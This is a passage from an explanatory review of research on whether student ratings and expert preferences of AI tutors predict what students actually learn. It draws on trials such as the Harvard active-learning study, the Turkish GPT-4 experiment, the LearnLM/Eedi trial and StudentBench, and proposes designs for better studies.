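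Open ratings also cover things that a blind comparison of texts can't. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger et al., 2026) studied 309 students who used an AI tutor for a semester in a university cybersecurity course. They sent it 142,526 messages, about 460 each, which is probably far more than the teaching assistants could have answered. In a survey at the end, students valued its constant availability but said it became less useful as the material got harder. Availability matters a great deal to a student who is stuck at midnight, but it has nothing to do with how well any single reply is written.

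The survey also asked students to compare the tutor with human teaching assistants. This comparison is hard to interpret as a judgement of AI answers. The researchers had instructed the tutor to guide students with questions and had given it no access to the solutions, so a student might prefer a human assistant for giving more direct help. The students also knew they were talking to an AI. Their overall judgement is still informative for a course that plans to use this tutor in the same way, because its students will have the same experience.

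Trust also affects what students do with an answer, which their ratings may not reflect. A student who distrusts an AI may check its explanation or skip it. Someone who feels less judged by an AI may ask it more questions. In the study by Vu and colleagues, five of the 27 students felt more pressure or anxiety with the supposed human, although that pressure also gave some people a reason to try harder.

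Morris and Maes warn that when teachers send AI-drafted feedback under their own names, students who suspect an AI wrote it may respond worse than if the teacher had said so. Their evidence comes from the comparison that was not randomised, and students who know their teacher may be less suspicious than strangers recruited online. A department could test how labels affect its own students by crediting the same checked drafts to "AI, reviewed by your teacher" for a random half of a class and to "AI" for the rest. It could then count how many of the suggested corrections each half made. Both labels would be true if the teacher had reviewed every draft.

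## Do students learn more from the answers they rate highly?

A student who makes every correction a tutor suggests may still be unable to write the next essay or program alone. To find out whether students learn more from help they rate highly, researchers have to collect the ratings and then test the same students without help. One of the clearest such experiments compared two ways of teaching physics, several years before AI tutors became common.

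### A lecture that felt better and taught less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group tried sample problems together before the instructor showed them the solutions. The other group watched a different instructor solve the same problems in a polished lecture. The groups swapped methods for the second class, which covered a new topic. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions, so the main difference was whether students attempted each problem before seeing the solution.

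At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to move an average student above about two-thirds of those who had heard the lecture. But their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes, and they were less keen to have all their physics courses taught that way.

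The test came straight after class, so it doesn't show how much students remembered later. The reversal also doesn't always occur. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a similar randomised trial in which medical students felt they had learned *more* in the active sessions. They already had degrees and had completed a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning.

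### Why ease feels like learning

Following a solution is easier than producing one, and students who can follow one may assume they could also produce it. A smooth lecture gives them no reason to doubt this. Students who attempt the problem first find out immediately what they can't do, which is unpleasant but useful. Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of their students, and 15 found the active classes disjointed. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

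Fluent delivery can make students feel they have learned more even when they haven't. In an experiment that Deslauriers and colleagues cite, students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or a halting one who avoided eye contact. Those who saw the halting lecturer expected to remember less, but they remembered just as much.

Beginners are especially likely to judge their learning by how smooth an explanation is, because they need to know some physics to notice that they have misunderstood it. In the Harvard study, students who started with a better grasp of mechanics had a sense of their own learning that matched their test results more closely. Similarly, a twelve-year-old may follow every sentence of an AI's explanation of winter and not realize that they can't explain the seasons until someone asks the question about January.

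Students can also learn to interpret effort differently. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining that hard work in class can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly. The course had no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds without the explanation.

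### Three ways a rating could predict learning

The claim that ratings predict learning can mean three different things:

1. **Across students:** students who rate a tutor highly learn more than classmates who rate the same tutor lower.
2. **Across tutors:** the tutor with the higher average rating teaches more.
3. **Across single answers:** students learn more from the answers they rate highly than from the others.

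One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose two AI tutors each teach a class, and half the students in each class give the lower of two possible ratings.

| | Lower raters | Higher raters |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | Rate it 4, score 60% | Rate it 5, score 70% |
| Tutor B | Rate it 3, score 70% | Rate it 4, score 80% |

In each tutor's class, students who give higher ratings also score 10 points higher. But tutor A's students give higher ratings on average than the other tutor's students (4.5 against 3.5) and score lower (65% against 75%). A school that used ratings to choose between the tutors would therefore pick the less effective one.

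The Harvard experiment mainly tests the claim about tutors, but it compares teaching methods instead of tutors. Its result does not mean that the individual students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least.

Universities have argued for decades about whether students learn more from the lecturers they rate highly, because many universities use student evaluations to judge lecturers. The usual evidence comes from courses where many sections have different teachers but take the same exam. Early reviews found a moderate correlation between teachers' ratings and their students' exam results. In 2017 Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalysed those studies and concluded that the correlation came largely from small studies, while large ones found little or none. Harvard Gazette's *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms* (2019) includes a comment that evaluations seem to be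 "completely uncorrelated with actual learning".

Whether students learn more from the answers they rate highly may depend on when researchers measure the learning. In 2010, Scott Carrell and James West published a study of the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in the more advanced courses that followed. A researcher who looked only at introductory course results would have concluded that evaluations identify good teachers.

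### Ratings of single messages

A large study at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to testing the claim about single answers. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined 10,235 programs that students submitted in an introductory computing course. When a program failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could rate the comment. The course used one version of the tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025.

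An AI judge, GPT-4.1, checked each comment against eight criteria for good teaching, such as whether it located the mistake, offered guidance and avoided giving away the answer. It then compared the student's program before and after the comment to judge whether the student had acted on each sentence and, if so, applied it correctly.

Students were more likely to call a comment helpful if they had used more of it. If a comment that nobody used had a 50% chance of a good rating, one would have about a 60% chance if every sentence in it influenced the next edit. Applying the advice correctly had a smaller effect, raising the chance from 50% to about 55%. Comments that offered guidance tended to get better ratings, and those that identified the mistake tended to get worse ones, other things being equal. The other teaching criteria had no clear link to ratings.

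Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' ratings of feedback are more strongly associated with what they do with it than with its teaching quality. Even together, though, the two explain almost nothing about why students rated one comment above another. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much it improved on a model without the information being tested. The model based on teaching criteria scored 0.0048, the one based on students' edits scored 0.0047, and the one with both scored 0.0064. Part of each score comes from information about which semester a comment came from.

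The results for the teaching criteria were weak because students had few bad comments to mark down. At least 88% of each tutor's comments met every criterion. A tutor that often missed the mistake might have received much lower ratings.

The link with successful edits is also partly built into the rating scale. The top option was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed", which encouraged students to judge a comment by whether their program now worked. A student can get a program working without learning anything.

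Students applied the advice they used correctly more often when the comment gave away the answer, and Niousha and colleagues suspect that they were copying. In 2024, students correctly applied 68% of the advice they used from such comments, compared with 51% for other comments. In 2025 the figures were 79% and 53%, although the tutor by then revealed the answer in only 0.35% of its comments. Students also rated comments that gave away the answer slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

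Niousha and colleagues did not test the students later without the tutor, so their study can't show whether students learned more from comments they rated highly. They say they do not treat perceived helpfulness as a measure of learning.

### What happens when the AI is taken away

Several trials have compared students who practised with AI to students who practised without it, then tested both groups unaided. They can test the claim about tutors if they also record what students thought of the help.

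The best-known trial took place in a Turkish high school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes how Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam, which everyone took without AI. Contractor and Reyes convert the 17% drop to 0.19 standard deviations, the scale used by other trials, which is less dramatic than the percentage sounds.

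Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answer. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, these students solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, but did about as well on the exam as students who had practised with a textbook and notes.

Students' impressions did not match these results. In Bastani and colleagues' surveys, the students with unrestricted access did not think they had learned less than the others. Those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the exam, but they had not. Both groups had done much better in practice than they did on the exam, and they may have judged their learning by the practice.

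*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) also found a gap between students' experience and their learning, though it measured no harm. In the trial, 275 students worked on a programming task with ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris that gave only hints, or with ordinary web resources. Both AI groups scored higher on the task than the web group and reported less frustration and mental effort. Neither did significantly better on conceptual understanding or on reading code. Students associated ChatGPT with ease and helpfulness, but only Iris increased their intrinsic motivation.

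The university's summary also says that the smooth progress with ChatGPT hides "less learning". Its own results don't support that, since they show no significant difference. With roughly 90 students in each group, the trial could have missed a gain or loss of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, so it doesn't show that the three groups learned equally either.

An older study, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), fits the same pattern. It followed 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 through ten Python sessions, one group with an AI that wrote code and the other without. Both groups felt that they had learned, and the AI group was more eager to continue. The AI group did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but the groups were almost level on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, the AI group was 0.41 standard deviations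 better at modifying code, a borderline significant difference. The students were probably right that they had learned, but their belief did not show which group had learned more.

Duke Kunshan University's *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026) describes a larger trial in which Li, Liu and Ye randomly assigned 583 college students on analytics courses to practise with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or a custom chatbot. The tool that helped most during practice did the most harm to exam performance. The trial focused more on learning than on students' opinions, so it tests the ratings only indirectly. But students who rate a tool by how much it helps them at the time would have favoured the one that harmed their exam performance most.

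### When ratings and learning agree

High ratings accompanied learning gains in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment at Middlebury College. Of the students who used AI, 88% found it somewhat or very helpful. Students with access to AI also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and their lead was the same size a week later. Cheating may account for up to a third of the first gain, because more students in the AI group broke the rules on that test.

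The 88% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that students learn more from help they rate highly, because each student used only one kind of help and couldn't compare a better tutor with a worse one. Students in Turkey might well have called GPT-4 helpful too, even though their exam scores were lower.

The same students were not always accurate about how much they had learned or how much AI helped. Before the first test, they rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. Those with AI rated themselves only 0.02 points higher than those without, although they had learned more. A week later, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test score, or would have changed it. Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated a gain of 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual 5.1, while those who had gone without it estimated that it would have raised their score by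 25.2 points.

Groups of students who gained more from AI also tended to believe that they had gained more. This gives some support to the claim that students learn more from answers they rate highly, although the students were estimating a test score, not rating answers. Asking students "how many more questions did this help you get right?" may be more useful than asking whether the help was good.

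How students used the AI probably explains the difference between Turkey and Middlebury better than their ratings do. In Turkey, the AI could do the practice that students needed to do themselves. At Middlebury, students most often asked it to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes see the same pattern across 13 randomised experiments, in which AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for learners, and gains from settings where it coached them.

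### A tutor that took longer and felt easier

Students may not always dislike help that makes them work, although the Harvard result might suggest that they do. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) compared written explanations with a Socratic AI tutor, which asks guiding questions and withholds the answer. The tutor took longer, as they had predicted. Contrary to their other predictions, it taught students more and did not feel more burdensome.

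They recruited 400 adults online who had failed to write an equation for a fence along a river. Each then tried three related problems, such as one about a fence with a gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a standard explanation, and a third read that explanation plus a few sentences about their own mistake. The fourth group chatted with the Socratic tutor, which asked about smaller parts of the problem until the person solved it or the tutor had replied six times.

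The Socratic group spent 13.3 minutes on the three problems, compared with about 7 minutes in the other groups. Even so, they found the session less draining (by 0.38 standard deviations) and less frustrating (by 0.39) than people who read explanations did. They also scored higher on harder versions of the practised problems.

Asher and colleagues compared the Socratic group with the two explanation groups, and compared all three with the group that saw only the answer. Combining the two comparisons gives a rough estimate, in standard deviations, of the effect of explanations alone.

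| | Rated the feedback more helpful | Felt better prepared | Scored higher on practised skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic tutoring, compared with explanations | +0.34 | +0.52 | +0.24 |
| Explanations, compared with the answer alone | about +0.34 | about +0.16 | about +0.11 |

Both steps raised the helpfulness rating by about the same amount, but the first may have taught people more than twice as much as the second. Each test-score figure has a large margin of error, about 0.24, so the gain from explanations could be zero. How prepared people felt distinguished the two steps better than how they rated the feedback.

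In this comparison, the better-liked tutor also taught more, at least on the practised skills. The advantage was barely significant (p = 0.048) and disappeared on two other questions, one like the original river problem and one that combined several skills. Students took the test minutes after the session. The Socratic group had also spent almost twice as long practising, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent those six extra minutes on more problems.

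One likely reason effort felt good here and bad at Harvard is that here it usually ended in success. The tutor led people to the right answer after 64% of their mistakes, and 89% of those who made a mistake corrected at least one with its help. The alternative was also less attractive, since it was a few lines of text rather than a polished lecture. Deslauriers and colleagues had guessed that nearly all students would prefer an expert private tutor to a lecture, so they did not think that students dislike every kind of active learning.

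In the same experiment's Socratic group, people who corrected more of their mistakes felt better prepared and scored higher. People who got a problem right the first time scored higher still, but didn't feel that they had learned much more. They were probably right, because they may already have known how to solve it. A test score measures everything a student knows, including what they knew before the tutoring, so researchers who correlate ratings with scores need to allow for what each student knew at the start.

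### The help people choose

People who compare two tutors may choose one but credit the other with teaching them. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025), 41 university instructors and teaching assistants spent ten minutes with each of two chatbots, discussing a teaching problem. One chatbot asked short, reflective questions, while the other gave long lists of suggestions and examples.

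The instructors preferred the chatbot with suggestions by 21 to 13. When they described what they had learned and would use in class, they credited the questioning one by 18 to 13. The two answers matched for only 39% of the instructors. Given these totals, unrelated answers would have matched for 30% to 34%, so an instructor's preference was a weak predictor of which chatbot they thought had taught them.

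The instructors themselves reported which tutor they preferred and which they had learned from, and nobody tested their learning or watched them teach. The chatbots also ran on different models, so the instructors may have preferred a stronger model rather than a style of conversation. Still, they were experienced adults who made both judgements within an hour, and many did not choose the tutor they thought they had learned from.

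Some students anticipate this tension. *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar, 2026) found that 52% of physics students wanted a chatbot that would guide them first and give the answer if they stayed stuck. Another 39.6% wanted direct answers, and only 7.6% wanted guidance alone. Students earned extra credit for the activity whatever their results, which may have made quick answers more attractive. The most popular choice closely resembles the Socratic tutor that Asher and colleagues tested, which also gave the answer in the end.

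Students' preferences also matter because students can't learn from a tutor they don't use. Asher and colleagues describe a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The typical student engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and the gains in test scores were small. A slightly less effective tutor that students used every time could have taught them more. To judge whether students will use a tutor, a school would do better to count how often they return to it than to ask how much they like it.

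None of these trials tests whether students learn more from the individual answers they rate highly, which is what a developer assumes when training a tutor on thumbs up and thumbs down. Researchers could test this in the Berkeley course. When a program fails, the tutor could show a hint to a random half of students and a full solution to the rest, and ask everyone to rate what they saw. A few days later, each student would try a similar problem without the tutor. If students rated the solutions higher but did better after the hints, training on those ratings would make the tutor worse. Researchers could also compare students who saw the same hint and had similar earlier marks, to see whether those who liked it more did better on the later problem.

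## Do experts' preferences predict what students learn?

Students often misjudge what helps them learn, so it seems sensible to ask experts, such as teachers, instead. To test whether experts' preferences predict learning, researchers would have experts choose between two answers or two tutors, randomly assign each student one of them, and later test the students without help. If the preferences predict learning, students who got the experts' choice should do better on the test.

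Hardly any study does all of this. The law study recorded which answers experts chose but not what students learned from them, and most trials of AI tutors don't collect experts' preferences. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns that rubric scores by people and delayed tests of students "are not interchangeable evidence". Schools may also be reluctant to give half their students the answer that experts like less, although doing so is unfair only if the experts are right about which answer teaches more.

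### What educators preferred

Google has tested its LearnLM models with both experts and students, but in separate studies. *LearnLM*, the 2024 evaluation, had educators play students in 49 scenarios, each with a learning goal, a personality and often some study material. About three reviewers then compared each pair of conversations on a seven-point scale. Their average preference for LearnLM was +31% over GPT-4o, +13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and +11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A score of 100% probably means that every reviewer chose the strongest option, in which case +11% is only about a third of a step on the scale.

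By 2025, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, experts made 4,306 assessments of 1,333 pairs of conversations. Excluding ties, they judged Gemini 2.5 Pro the better tutor in 61% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, 71% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74% with OpenAI's o3 and 82% with GPT-4o. In their comments, they praised Gemini for making the student do the work and criticised the other models for giving away answers.

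### A trial in five schools

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, report a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Some students received a written hint whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong. The others got a chat session, and the platform randomly assigned each session to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor read each message LearnLM drafted and could send, edit or replace it.

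The 17 tutors sent 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, often to remove an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The table shows success rates adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| After the help, students... | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the question they had missed | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
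| Solved at least one question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Solved the next topic's first problem | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of transfer, although it covers only students who reached the next topic on the same day. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. But the comparison includes only 328 sessions with LearnLM and 376 with human tutors, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 points.

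These results are consistent with the experts' approval of LearnLM, since its students did about as well as those with human tutors, and perhaps better. But they can't validate that approval, because the tutors rewrote the drafts they disliked, so students never received them. The trial also had no second AI tutor that experts liked less, so it can't show whether their strong preference for LearnLM predicts learning. Students might have done equally well with a supervised GPT-4o. Educators also hadn't judged the version of LearnLM used in the classrooms in either set of blind comparisons.

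Approving a message is also a weaker judgement than preferring it, because a tutor with several students waiting may send a draft that is only good enough. In a survey after the trial, 82.4% of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was helping them support several students at once.

A larger Google trial has the same limitation. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when teachers in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons. The researchers compared these classes with classes taught in the ordinary way, so the trial can't show whether students would have learned less from an AI tutor that experts liked less.

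### What the tutors changed

The tutors' edits in the UK trial suggest what experts add. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%). Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% adjusted its tone. In one case, a student had already found the right answer, and LearnLM drafted a question about why it was right. The tutor replaced the question with a short explanation of the algebra.

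LearnLM's questions were usually sound, but the questioning sometimes continued after the student had lost patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Tutors also added information that LearnLM could not have had, such as the fact that they had helped the same student twice before.

In the blind comparisons, educators had praised AI tutors for guiding students with questions and holding back the answer. When the students were real teenagers, the most frequent correction to the AI's tutoring was to do less of this. Experts reading a transcript can see that the student kept going, and they know the student is a colleague playing a part, who is unlikely to give up in frustration. This may lead them to overrate persistent questioning, though a few of the educators who played students complained about it. One called LearnLM "too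 reticent to help by giving answers".

The pacing edits affected only about one draft in nine, and nobody knows whether they helped. Some students may have learned less because a tutor let them leave early. To find out, Eedi could send the original draft to a random half of students and the edited version to the rest whenever a tutor wanted to change only the pacing. If students who got the edited messages did better on the next topic, the tutors' judgement of pacing would have predicted learning.

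### Twelve AI tutors and one exam

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full test by measuring how much students learned from different AI tutors and having experts compare the same tutors' teaching materials. Students took a practice test for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, then spent an hour with a tutor and took a second test without help. The researchers randomly assigned each student in the AI group to one of 13 tutors, without telling them which model it was.

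Separately, 51 experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 blind comparisons, each between two AI tutors' lesson plans for the same student. They judged whether each plan covered the right topics in a sensible order and whether its practice problems were suitable and correct. They clearly preferred some AI tutors to others, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well.

The students' results did not show which tutors taught better. For the 12 AI tutors that taught both mathematics and verbal reasoning, average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, a range not much wider than chance would produce if all 12 taught equally well. A test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.755). The three Opus tutors ranked 1st, 6th and 10th. Their gains averaged 14.1 points, compared with 13.8 for all 12, so choosing Opus because the experts preferred it would have made almost no difference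 to a school's results on this exam.

The experts' judgements may still have been useful. In mathematics, students tended to dispute fewer of an AI tutor's practice answers when the experts preferred its problems (a rank correlation of 0.71), which suggests that the experts were good at spotting faulty problems. The tutors may also have been too similarly effective for any judgement to predict which would teach more. Experts could still be right that a good plan teaches more than a very bad one.

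The experts also judged only the plans and practice problems, while students spent the hour in conversation. A tutor can depart from a mediocre plan when a student is confused, or follow an excellent one too rigidly. A proper test of expert preferences would need experts to compare the conversations too.

They did score the conversations with an automatic checklist of six signs of good tutoring, such as asking the student to explain. Human tutors showed about 61% of these signs on average, fewer than any AI tutor, yet their students gained 14.9 points. The checklist may underrate the human tutors, because it looks for particular wording and they were speaking rather than typing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tutor who does more of what researchers recommend will teach more.

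Giving the AI tutors more teaching advice didn't reliably help either. In a pilot with three models, students gained 14.3 points when the instructions were minimal and 8.9 when they included detailed guidance, such as having students attempt a problem before giving hints. With two other models, gains were higher with the detailed guidance. None of the differences was statistically reliable.

### Can observers recognise an effective teacher?

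Schools often judge teachers by watching their lessons, which raises the same question about human teachers. *Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?* (Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu, 2011) reports three experiments in which judges rated teachers whose effect on test scores the researchers already knew. Each experiment made the task easier than the last. In all three, the judges agreed closely with each other but were poor at identifying the effective teachers.

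They may all have been responding to things that are easy to see in a lesson, such as a calm class and a clear, confident teacher. Experts reading a transcript of an AI tutor could be misled in the same way.

The Measures of Effective Teaching project later ran a version of the full test on teachers in the United States. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* explains that the researchers first measured each teacher's effectiveness, then randomly assigned classes to teachers the following year. J-PAL's *Identifying Effective Teachers in the United States* reports that the measures accurately identified the stronger teachers. The researchers had to correct statistically for the many students who changed class or school, or never joined their assigned class.

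The project combined classroom observations with student surveys and the test gains of each teacher's previous students, so its success is consistent with the earlier experiments. It shows that researchers can identify effective teachers in advance, but not that observers can do so by watching lessons alone. Blazar (2015) wrote that research using classroom observations had not yet settled which teaching practices raise achievement. If researchers do not agree on what to look for in a lesson, experts comparing two AI tutors may well be looking for the wrong things.

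### What experts no longer notice

Knowing a subject well can make it harder to judge an explanation. With practice, experts combine several steps of reasoning into one and stop noticing the separate steps. They can then read an answer that skips two steps and think it is complete.

Suppose a law student asks whether someone can still cancel the prize for the race to Alcatraz after the swimmers have started. One answer is, "No, an offer for a unilateral contract becomes irrevocable once performance begins." A contracts professor will find this accurate and pleasantly brief. A beginner may not know that a unilateral contract is one you accept by doing something instead of promising to do it, or that diving in counts as beginning performance. The professor fills in both facts without noticing, so the answer seems clearer than it would to a beginner.

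Mathematics teachers have made this kind of mistake about difficulty. In research published in 2000, Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger asked teachers to rank algebra problems from easiest to hardest. High-school teachers tended to expect word problems to be harder than the matching equations, but students solved the word problems more often. Someone fluent in algebra sees the equation as the simple part of a word problem, but a beginner may find the story easier to reason about.

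Teaching experience can correct some of this, because teachers see where students go wrong. The Eedi tutors knew when to stop asking questions partly because the student could complain. Experts who judge a written answer don't get that feedback, and educators who play the student can't easily forget what they know.

### A decisive study for short answers

Researchers could extend the law study to test directly whether experts' preferences predict learning. They would start with pairs of answers to the same question, remove any pair containing an answer that experts consider harmful, and have an expert panel choose blind between the answers in each remaining pair. Students who could not yet answer the question would read one of the two answers, chosen at random. A week later, the students would try a new problem that needs the same idea. Markers would grade their work without knowing which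 answer each student had read.

Suppose 60% of students solve the new problem after reading the answer that experts rejected and 65% after reading the one they preferred. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,470 results in each group, or roughly 2,900 in all. About 300 students could provide these if each worked on ten questions and was randomly assigned one of the two answers for each question.

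That figure applies only if the preferred answer helps equally on every question, which is unlikely. If its advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers need more results to draw a conclusion about answers in general, and how many they need depends heavily on the number of questions they use.

| Questions in the study | Results needed | Students, at ten questions each |
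|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 13,600 | about 1,360 |
| 100 | about 4,300 | about 430 |
| 200 | about 3,500 | about 350 |

Researchers who used only the law study's 40 questions would therefore have to recruit over 900 more students than if they wrote another 60 questions.

Researchers would also have to separate the experts' judgement from any general advantage of AI answers. If AI answers usually taught more, a panel that always chose the AI would appear to predict learning even if it couldn't tell a good AI answer from a bad one. The test therefore needs cases in which experts prefer the professor's answer. If their judgement is sound, students should learn more from the professor's answer in those cases and more from the AI's in the others. Experts preferred the professor's answer in only about a quarter of the votes in the law study, so researchers should collect extra pairs and select equal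 numbers of each kind.

Half the experts could choose the answer they would rather give a student, as the law professors did, and the other half could predict which answer would lead more students to solve the new problem. Predicting a test result gives experts a reason to look for the step a beginner will miss, so their predictions may reflect knowledge about learning that their preferences don't.
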